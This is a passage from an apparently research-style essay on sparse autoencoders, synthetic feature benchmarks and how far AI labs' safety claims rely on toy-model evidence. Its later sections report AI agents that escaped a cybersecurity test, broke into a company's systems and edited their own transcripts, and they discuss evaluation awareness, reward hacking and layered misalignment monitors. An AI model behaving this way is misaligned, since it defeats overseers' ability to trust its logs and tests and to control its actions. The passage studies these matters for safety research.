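None of these signs was clear in a six-layer language model trained on Wikipedia. In the layer the researchers took as representative, even the largest autoencoders had no dead latents, the losses had no obvious peak, and autoencoders of different sizes often learned quite different features. They could not tell whether they had found the model's features. Their possible explanations included autoencoders that were too small or undertrained, noise in real activations, unrealistic feature statistics in the synthetic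 data, and features that have no single consistent direction.

Sharkey later strongly suspected undertraining, in which case the mismatch would be partly due to a fault in the experiment rather than a difference between toy and real features. Sharkey also regretted the report's tentative estimate that a model of width 256 held over 100,000 features, because many readers took it too seriously. The estimate relied on the first sign, since the absence of dead latents suggested that the model had more features than the autoencoder had latents. That rule came from synthetic data, and no one yet knew whether it applied to language models.

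Later work, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained better autoencoders on language models and found many interpretable latents. But the third sign is still missing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features. Either many latents are not true features, or each autoencoder is too small to find all the features and finds a different subset.

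One toy argument from the discussion of the report did apply to language models. Suppose a single latent with value x has to reconstruct the number 2, and the loss is the squared error plus the latent's value, (2 − x)² + x. The loss is lowest at x = 1.5, so the penalty makes the latent's value too low. Researchers have seen the same shrinkage in language models. The argument depends only on the autoencoder's loss, which is the same in both settings, so it applies even when the model's features are unknown.

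### Sixteen thousand known features

The synthetic data of 2022 had only twice as many features as dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation as follows:

1. Draw a random number for every feature, with some correlation between them. A feature fires if its number is above a threshold, which is set so that the commonest features fire on up to 40% of samples and the rarest on about one in 2,000.
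2. Give each firing feature a random strength.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. A child feature can fire only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two children of the same parent never fire together.
4. Add up the directions of the remaining active features, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant vector.

About 34 features are active at a time. The feature directions are random, with a small adjustment to reduce their overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect language models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents, so they recommend autoencoders with only 4,096 latents.

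They compared several designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents:

| Design | How it works |
|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest latents across a batch, so the number can vary between inputs |
| JumpReLU | Gives each latent its own learned threshold |
| Matryoshka | Must also reconstruct the input from smaller subsets of its latents |
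| Matching pursuit | Picks latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over |

They tested all of these except TopK, along with a standard autoencoder that uses an L1 penalty. The results reproduced five findings from language models:

- Matryoshka autoencoders have the best latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching-pursuit autoencoders reconstruct best but have poor latents.
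- Autoencoder latents detect features less well than supervised probes do.
- Letting more latents fire catches more of a feature's appearances but causes more false alarms.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on their benchmark transfers to language models. The agreement is some evidence for this, but they already knew all five findings. Some would also be likely on many kinds of data. For example, matching pursuit searches harder for a good reconstruction than the other designs, so it should reconstruct well whatever the features are. A stronger test would be to rank new designs on synthetic data before trying them on language models.

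The benchmark did help explain the matching-pursuit result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the same features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, with fewer dimensions producing more overlap between features. More overlap improved reconstruction for matching pursuit and worsened it for every other design, but matching pursuit's latents also matched the true features less well. They conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstruction. This is plausible, because 25 well-chosen directions can cover more of a small space than of a large one, whether or not they are the true directions. Nobody could have run this experiment on a language model, because it requires known features and control over their overlap.

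### When failure on easy data counts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Every feature in their synthetic data has a single direction, as the designers of sparse autoencoders assume. They argue that a method that fails on this data has little hope of working on a language model, where the assumption may not hold. Success on the benchmark is weaker evidence than failure, because a language model may contain difficulties that the synthetic data lack.

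Suppose a hypothetical method has a 50% chance of working on language models. It passes a test on synthetic features with probability 0.9 if it works on language models and 0.5 if it doesn't. Failing the test lowers the chance that the method works on language models to 17%, while passing raises it only to 64%.

This depends on the 0.9, which assumes that the synthetic data are easier in nearly every way that matters. If a method that works on language models would pass only 60% of the time, failing the test lowers the chance just to 44%. The synthetic data could be harder than real activations in at least three ways:

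- Their directions are random, whereas training can arrange directions to suit the features. When the networks of Elhage and colleagues had enough room, for example, they put features that often fire together at right angles.
- Interference in the synthetic data is accidental, whereas Prieto and colleagues found that related features can help to reconstruct each other.
- The experimenter has to guess how many features there are, how much they overlap and how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that nobody knows the right settings for a language model.

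The inference also depends on what counts as failure. No autoencoder in the tests recovered the features perfectly, but partial recovery might be enough for a researcher who needs only the most common features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders, not the hypothesis that features are directions. Their results show that autoencoders can fail even when the hypothesis is true, so the failures of autoencoders on language models do not prove it false. But nonlinear features could still make autoencoders perform worse on language models, and synthetic data without such features cannot show whether they do.

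### Good reconstruction without the true features

A second synthetic test produced much worse recovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. They gave each autoencoder the same number of latents and set it to use about 20 at a time, matching the average number of active features. They counted a feature as recovered if any latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

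When every feature fired equally often, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When firing rates varied widely, as they appear to in language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

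A good reconstruction therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the true features. Whether the recovery rates say much about language models is less clear. Korznikov and colleagues argue that their features are independent and that a more realistic setting would only be harder, but their data are also unusually crowded. With random directions and equally strong features, the typical interference in reading one feature is roughly √((k − 1)/m) times the feature's own strength, where k features are active in m dimensions:

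| Setting | Active at once | Dimensions | Typical interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| SynthSAEBench | 34 | 768 | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B, if 160 features are active | 160 | 2,304 | 26% |

The last row is a rough guide, because 160 is the number of latents that Korznikov and colleagues allowed in one of their autoencoders, not a count of the model's features. If that number is roughly right, reading a feature is easier in the language model than in their synthetic data. TopK's success shows that the true directions could be found even in the crowded setting, so the other three designs did fail, but they might fail less badly in a less crowded one.

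Rankings on synthetic data can also change between studies. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka matched the true features least well. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, it had the best latents. The two groups used different recovery scores and training settings. Anyone choosing a design for language models based on synthetic results would have to decide which study to follow.

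### Random baselines on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from the language model Gemma-2-2B. Since they had no true features to compare with, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn less. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each latent fires, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. The three restricted versions had:

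- a frozen decoder, with random directions that never change;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points;
- a frozen encoder, with random weights that determine what each latent responds to.

If a score measures whether an autoencoder has learned the model's features, the ordinary version should score much higher. The table shows results for BatchTopK on one layer. The probe columns give the accuracy of a predictor that detects a concept from one or five latents. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

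| Version | Variance explained | One-latent probe | Five-latent probe | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close. One language model described each latent from texts that activated it, and another used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

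Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The one-latent probe is the clearest case, because among an autoencoder's 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by chance even if their directions are random.

However, the abstract's statement that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is too strong. The abstract compares the trained autoencoder with the frozen decoder on probing and with the soft-frozen decoder on causal editing, but no single baseline comes close on everything. Across all the layers and models tested, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

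The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Suppose a latent's direction is 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a feature direction at right angles to it. This combined direction has length 1 and stays within the limit, and its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent has learned a lot about the feature. The limit doesn't apply to its encoder. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the limit almost certainly prevents every soft-frozen latent from pointing exactly along a given feature's direction, but a latent could respond to the feature and help to edit it without an exact match.

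Some tests do separate trained directions from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on how GPT-2 small chooses a name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The task was to edit only a few latents so that the model behaved as if the prompt had been different. Autoencoders with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones. This test is harder to pass by chance because a few latents have to control the right part of the computation, not merely correlate with a concept.

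TopK recovered features best in the synthetic data, but on Gemma-2-2B its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified setting. That goes beyond their evidence, because the same paper argues that the scores cannot show whether an autoencoder has learned true features. The scores would be much the same whether or not TopK recovers more of Gemma's features than other designs do.

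### Untrained transformers

Another control randomises the language model but still trains the autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied it to Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, autoencoders trained on activations from randomly initialised models scored similarly on interpretability and reconstruction to those trained on activations from trained models.

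An untrained transformer has learned nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the words in the text. A latent that responds to a particular word can therefore be easy to describe whether or not the model has been trained. A high interpretability score may show that a latent responds to something recognisable in the text without showing that the model learned to represent it.

### Chess and Othello as a middle case

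Models trained on board games are a middle case between synthetic data and language models. Researchers train a transformer on lists of moves, and it learns to represent the board because the legal moves depend on where the pieces are. Researchers don't choose the model's features, but they know the position of every piece, so they can check whether an autoencoder has found this part of what the model represents.

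Shi and colleagues report the results of Karvonen and colleagues, who used two scores in 2024. Coverage measures how well single latents detect properties of the board, such as a knight on a certain square. Board reconstruction measures how well the reliable latents together predict the whole position in new games. For chess, the best results were:

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
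| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Unlike the interpretability scores for Pythia, these scores clearly separate trained from untrained models. The autoencoders therefore captured information that the chess model had learned. They also missed much of the information in the model, since the probes could recover nearly all of it.

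Even with a known board, the researchers needed further controls. At an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, autoencoders still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction because many pieces had not moved and their squares were easy to guess. Excluding pieces on their starting squares lowered the score to 0.01. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent control in the benchmarks for language models, where a latent might also score well by detecting something that merely accompanies a concept.

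The board-game scores also differed between autoencoders that were indistinguishable on the usual scores, which did not use the board. Those with 8,192 latents recovered the board better than those with 4,096.

Board games are still a partial test. Low coverage can mean that the model hardly represents a property, and probes also did less well on 6 of 15 chess strategy concepts. A board also has a short, exact description, whereas nobody can list everything a language model needs to track in a text. The results show that autoencoders can find learned information in a trained network, but coverage may differ for text.

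### Marking the benchmarks against known features

Researchers can also use synthetic data to test the scores themselves, since many scores for language models are hard to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, by David Chanin, tests SAEBench, the most widely used set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, scored them on synthetic versions of the benchmarks, and compared the scores with how well the autoencoders' latents matched the true features.

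Three types of score could be tested this way. Sparse probing detects a concept from a few latents. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as examples in which every doctor is male. It then deletes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents that matter most for detecting one class and measures whether other classes can still be detected.

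| Score | Correlation with the match to true directions |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combined concepts | +0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | −0.03 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | +0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | −0.64 |

Chanin also built an oracle, an artificial autoencoder that holds 4,096 of the true directions and returns their exact values. On spurious correlation removal with the standard 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the oracle, so the score must depend on something besides feature recovery.

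Sparse probing came out best, but its score hardly distinguishes a moderately good autoencoder from a much better one. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with more than 99% accuracy for nearly every trained autoencoder, although the average match between latents and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across autoencoders.

This audit is itself a toy experiment, so applying its conclusions to language models requires another argument. A single synthetic counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a score tracks feature recovery whatever the features are like. But the advice to stop using the score on language models does need the extra argument, because it assumes that the score fails to track recovery there too.

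When Chanin varied the synthetic data, the correlation for spurious correlation removal ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Some of that spread is noise from testing each autoencoder only once, but how well a score performs seems to depend partly on the feature law. If so, sparse probing's good result might also depend on it.

The reasoning is also somewhat circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the realism of SynthSAEBench partly by showing that it reproduces SAEBench results, such as the strong performance of Matryoshka. The audit then uses SynthSAEBench to decide which parts of SAEBench to trust. Some of the reproduced results come from other studies, so the circularity isn't fatal, but the two benchmarks support each other less than two independent sources would.

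The audit's tests on real activations avoid this difficulty. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation with 500 latents both got worse as the autoencoders trained, which would imply that training harms the autoencoders. When Chanin repeated targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed, the standard deviation was 23% of the average score. Together with the synthetic results, these make a good case against the two scores.

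The audit could not test automated interpretability or the causal editing score on synthetic data, because both require real language. These are two of the scores on which Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen autoencoders came closest to trained ones, so some of the most doubtful scores cannot be checked with synthetic data.

### Probes and steering

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing whether autoencoders help with a practical task. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues used them to detect concepts in text. If latents correspond to a model's features, we might expect a detector that uses a few latents to do well when examples are scarce or unreliable. They compared such detectors with an ordinary linear probe, logistic regression on the full activations, under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training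 data.

Shi and colleagues report that the autoencoder-based detectors did worse on average in every condition, although they did better on some datasets. Adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently help.

Other studies have reported better results for autoencoders in classifying text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the findings need not conflict, because the studies differed in how they selected latents, how they combined them across a text, and which baseline they used. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, for instance, latents combined across a whole text had an apparent advantage over ordinary probes, but it shrank when the comparison probe could also use the whole text.

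SynthSAEBench reproduces a gap between latents and probes using synthetic features that are simple directions. Probes trained with the true labels averaged an F1 score of 0.974, while the latents of the best autoencoders averaged about 0.88. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed appearances and false alarms. A similar gap in a language model could therefore occur even if the model's features are simple directions.

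The two results are only loosely comparable, though. SynthSAEBench counted a latent as detecting its feature whenever the latent was active at all, while Kantamneni and colleagues trained a classifier on selected latents, which can ignore weak activity and combine several latents. When the audit trained classifiers on 16 latents in the same synthetic data, they detected single features almost perfectly for nearly every autoencoder. The synthetic data therefore reproduce poor detection by individual latents more clearly than they reproduce the result for language models.

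Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend autoencoders on a different task, steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen topic. They reply to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which simple methods steered better than autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the latents' labels, written by language models, were poor. They instead matched latents in Gemma 2 to tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and kept the best matches.

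With these labels, steering through autoencoders scored close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but below prompting, which simply asks the model to write about the topic. The comparison with LoRA may favor the autoencoders, because the LoRA score came from the original benchmark, which used different topics. Prompting scored higher on the new, simpler topics than on the original ones, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each latent, while the original benchmark used one strength for all.

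Jørgensen and Hansen's result provides evidence of a causal link between latents and what the model writes. They originally kept only latents that passed a test of their effect on the model's output. Dropping this test made little difference, so latents chosen because they respond to a topic also tended to make the model write about it. The result does not rebut Kantamneni and colleagues, since a latent can be good for steering and still detect its topic less reliably than a probe.

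They also found it better to use only tags with at least 50 posts. One reason they suggest is that autoencoders are more likely to learn common topics. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders likewise recovered mostly the frequent features in synthetic data. Researchers could test the suggestion by counting how often named topics occur in an autoencoder's training text and checking whether the rarer topics more often lack a good latent.

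## How far safety claims depend on toy evidence

An autoencoder with no latent for a rare topic may still be useful for steering. But interpretability researchers originally hoped to list a network's features completely enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. Laboratories now make much narrower safety claims based on their models' internals, and few of these claims depend on evidence from toy models.

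### The plan to list every feature

Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say with confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They knew of no way to show this, but they thought a complete list of features would help. Researchers could then make claims about all of a network's features instead of only the ones they had found, and the list would include dangerous features that nobody had thought to look for.

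According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a list of all a model's features would probably include one for deception. A model that understands the world has to represent deception, if only to follow the plot of a novel. The paper suggests a narrower safety claim, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a task.

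Superposition makes it hard to list a network's features. If each neuron represents one feature, a list of neurons is already a list of features. If the feature directions are at right angles but do not line up with neurons, researchers can find one direction, remove it from the activations and look for the next in what remains. This procedure fails when directions overlap, because removing one also removes part of others.

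Elhage and colleagues described three ways around the problem:

- Train a network without superposition. In their toy networks, a penalty on hidden activity achieves this at the cost of a higher loss.
- Train an ordinary network and find its feature directions afterwards, as researchers now try to do with sparse autoencoders.
- Reduce superposition a little and then look for the directions. A trained network should already have about the amount of superposition that minimises its loss, so a small change in either direction should cost almost nothing.

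They believed that all three would work on toy models and that all three looked very difficult for modern language models.

The plan has several premises, with different kinds of support:

| Premise | Where its support comes from |
|---|---|
| Each feature has a direction | Mostly real networks, since the toy model assumes it |
| A method can find every direction | Toy settings alone |
| Researchers can tell when the list is complete | Toy settings alone |
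| The listed features account for what the network does | Tests on language models, which have so far left a remainder |

The plan does not assume superposition. Listing a language model's features would be easier if the model did not use it, so the best-known toy result describes an obstacle to the plan. The two premises that rest only on toy settings are about finding features, and neither is well supported. Methods tested on synthetic data recover anywhere from almost none of the features to almost all of them. Conjecture's researchers found signs of a complete list in synthetic data, but those signs did not appear clearly in a language model.

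The option of removing superposition altogether also depends on toy results. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that if a sharp boundary separates networks with superposition from those without it, every model may have a regime where superposition disappears. But the boundaries are not always sharp, even in toy networks, and they move with the activation function. Even if the regime exists, reaching it could require a large tradeoff. Language models can produce facts about people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens, and features that rare benefit most from sharing dimensions.

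In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that features which often fire together tended to be at right angles, so a researcher could describe the network quite simply for a narrow range of inputs. They warned against settling for this partial description because they thought safety claims would need one that holds for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

### What an incomplete list can rule out

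The autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet came closest to the spirit of the plan. Some of their latents respond to deception, power-seeking, flattery and security flaws in code. Shi and colleagues point out that these examples are selected successes, and that the researchers who trained the autoencoders tuned the strength of their interventions by hand. Those researchers expected to be orders of magnitude short of a full list.

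A list of a model's latents can show that a feature is present, but it is weak evidence that a feature is absent. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain dangerous feature, and they search the latents and do not find it. If the search would find such a feature nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 1%, but if it would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%.

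To claim that a feature is absent, researchers need to know how often their search misses features that are present. For features that nobody has named, they can measure this miss rate only in toy settings, where they know the full list of features. A claim of absence therefore depends on toy evidence for the miss rate, even if the researchers making it have never studied a toy network.

Latents also miss part of what happens in a layer. When researchers trace circuits, they keep the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild as an extra component called an error node. According to Shi and colleagues, one group found that removing the error nodes from a model's main stream of activations severely disrupted the model. Newer methods for frontier models add the errors back so that the reconstructed model matches the original exactly on a given prompt. Because adding them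 back guarantees the match, the match is not evidence that the latents explain the behaviour. A dangerous computation could run through the errors without appearing in the list of latents.

Researchers can miss a feature even when an autoencoder has a latent for it. Training penalizes active latents, which favors using one latent where two would be accurate. Suppose an autoencoder has a latent for deception and another for forged documents. It may fold the deception direction into the forgery latent and leave the general deception latent inactive whenever a forgery appears. A researcher who watches the deception latent would then miss every forgery. Shi and colleagues call this absorption and describe a case with just two features at right angles, so the cause is the penalty, not superposition.

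Joshi and colleagues compare the general difficulty to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a search that finds no features does not show that they are absent unless it would have detected them if they were present.

### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the model's capabilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". These methods include sparse autoencoder latents and attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how latents influence one another and the output.

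One use concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass every test and still be dangerous. Anthropic therefore inhibited the internal representations of evaluation awareness, then ran behavioural audits on the altered model and tested it for deception, flattery and harmful behaviour as an agent. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes the same approach in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

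For that model, Anthropic also trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers picked out the latents that mattered by using gradients to estimate how much a small change in each one would change the output.

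Another tool in the Opus 4.6 audit, the natural language autoencoder, does not use sparse latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model as a pair. One copy turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In the audit, the descriptions pointed to cases in which Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test without writing this anywhere.

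Like a sparse autoencoder, such a pair could rebuild activations well from misleading descriptions, because training doesn't explicitly reward true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with other methods, including changes to the prompt. They also tested the tool on a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. Automated investigators that used the descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with the model than those with baseline tools. Because researchers know which flaw they planted, they can estimate how often an audit misses planted flaws in a real language model, without using a toy network. To apply that estimate to natural flaws, they still have to assume that those are about as easy to find.

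Anthropic's risk reports come close to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August makes a claim of absence, that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across the board is very unlikely. It gives four grounds:

- experience with earlier Anthropic models;
- experience with training processes that Anthropic designed adversarially;
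- the particular training processes behind the current models;
- the alignment assessment of those models.

The grounds for the safety claim include neither a complete list of features nor a theory of superposition. Evidence from the model's internals could enter through the alignment assessment, as it did for Opus 4.6. In another risk report, Anthropic cites interpretability work, which it calls exploratory, as part of the evidence that its model could not undermine the assessment. Tests of the model's reliability on complex tasks and its ability to hide messages in text support the same claim.

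Anthropic's overall risk estimate has also changed for reasons unrelated to features. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are evidence from observed behaviour.

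### What OpenAI and others claim

OpenAI relies on model internals mainly for monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers, in order: probes on the model's activations, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation. People then respond. OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to get past it.

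OpenAI's broader measurements mostly concern behaviour. *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides them into fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. OpenAI also looks for problems that nobody anticipated, the same "unknown unknowns" that Elhage and colleagues hoped to find in a list of features, but it searches for them in conversations. Users often react when a model has failed to help them, even if they have not noticed the failure, and a reasoning model analyses these reactions to identify what went wrong. This method can find a problem only after it has affected someone, whereas a complete list of features might reveal it earlier.

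*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a similar claim about monitoring. It reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is when a model earns its reward by cheating at a task. It also describes probes that detect it in real time.

Interpretability played no visible part in the investigation of one of the most serious AI incidents so far. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had tried to edit their transcripts, and METR found small successful edits in about 7% of those it evaluated. Neither METR's 91-page report nor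 OpenAI's report contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said the model was unavailable to its own researchers too.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported weak results from sparse autoencoders on safety tasks, and later that year it proposed a different way to choose and judge methods. In a December post quoted by Henry, the team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents that work in complex environments and reason at length. Joshi and colleagues describe the new approach, pragmatic interpretability, as repeated testing against measurable stand-ins for the real goal, instead of trying to explain behaviour from a model's internals.

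Other results agree for concepts that researchers can name in advance. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, where all five methods trained on labelled examples detected the concepts better than autoencoder latents did. For the smaller model, the researchers had to use an autoencoder made for a different version of that model, which may have put the autoencoder at a disadvantage. Autoencoders can still suggest concepts that nobody has thought to label, which this comparison did not test. Finding unexpected features was one of the original reasons for wanting a list of features.

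A method that has to succeed on a measurable task needs no support from toy networks. But external validity is still a question, because researchers have to infer from the test cases to deployment. Joshi and colleagues note that interventions often work on a benchmark and then fail when the inputs change, and argue that researchers should state the conditions under which they expect success to carry over. DeepMind's approach still requires an inference, but a shorter one, because the test cases and deployment involve the same model.

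### Which claims depend on a toy premise

A safety claim depends on toy evidence to the extent that it would lose support if the relevant toy premise were false. A claim with no other evidence would lose all its support, a claim with some other evidence would lose part of it, and a claim that never relied on the premise would lose none, though it may still be wrong for other reasons.

| Claim | Toy premise | If the premise is false |
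|---|---|---|
| A complete list of features shows that no deception feature takes part in a dangerous circuit (a hope from 2022) | Methods that recover every feature in toy networks also do so in language models | Falls |
| Developers can remove superposition completely from a language model (also a hope) | The sharp boundaries in toy networks also exist in language models | Falls |
| A latent in Claude 3 Sonnet or Mythos Preview is the model's own feature for deception or avoiding suspicion | Autoencoder latents match true features | Weakens |
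| Altering evaluation awareness shows how a model behaves when it does not recognise a test | The altered directions carry all of the awareness and little else | Weakens |
| A probe detects reward hacking on the tested cases | None | Stands |
| Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test without writing so | None | Stands |
| Unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in Anthropic's models | None among the four main grounds | Stands, or weakens slightly if the assessment relied on latents |

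Only the two hopes from 2022 would fall. None of the laboratories' current claims rests on toy evidence alone.

Safety claims based on probes depend least on toy evidence. A researcher trains a probe on labelled activations from the model in question and counts its mistakes on new ones. That count is correct whether or not the layer is in superposition. The result establishes only an association between activations and labels, but a monitor needs nothing more. Toy results still give a reason to test probes on inputs that combine features in unusual ways, because features that rarely fire together in the test data could interfere when they do.

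The results of interventions on real models also hold without support from toy models. Shi and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% when the researchers added harmful intent. Suppressing a single latent linked to refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The latent clearly affects these answers, whether or not it matches one of the model's true features.

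The experiments on evaluation awareness are harder to classify because they involve a claim that awareness is absent. If the model behaves well after researchers suppress the directions they found, it may be doing so without awareness of the test, or some awareness may remain in directions they did not find. The suppression might also disturb other features whose directions overlap with the suppressed ones. Researchers can check for this damage by testing unrelated abilities, but ruling out remaining awareness is harder because they need to know they have found every direction that carries it.

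This kind of damage does occur in image generators. Shi and colleagues report that suppressing latents to erase a concept left visible flaws in 43% to 61% of images, compared with 1% to 2% for the unmodified generators. The latents worked better for detecting the concept than for controlling it. When researchers used them only to locate the concept and then replaced those parts of the image's representation, one method's rate of flawed images fell from 57% to about 16%.

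### How an error in the toy work could still spread

Toy work could affect safety claims even where no one cites it, because it supplied many of the concepts behind interpretability tools and the tests for them. If researchers are wrong to think of activations as sparse sums of directions, they may build several tools that all miss the same dense or curved structure, and agreement between those tools would be less reassuring than it looks. For example, attribution graphs and autoencoder latents both assume sparse features, so a finding that appears in both has less independent support than one also supported by a written description of the activations or an experiment that changes the prompt. Likewise, in the Bayesian model of analogue experiments, sources that share an assumption cannot give strong evidence for it.

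A direct test on the model can keep such an error out of the conclusion. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Marks and colleagues, who trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted the answer perfectly. A person read descriptions of the 67 latents that mattered most in Pythia-70M and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing 55 random latents left it unchanged. The edit worked whatever the latents really are. But the researchers already knew about the bias and could use a balanced test set to check that it was gone, and no such test set exists for a danger that nobody has identified.

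Small models are worth studying even if their results don't transfer to safety claims. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point to a small transformer that did modular addition with sines and cosines, like the network of Prieto and colleagues. Researchers understood its method only afterwards. Small networks can therefore reveal kinds of computation that nobody would have thought to look for in a large one. Sharkey and colleagues also consider model organisms, test systems named after biology's laboratory animals, useful for checking hypotheses.

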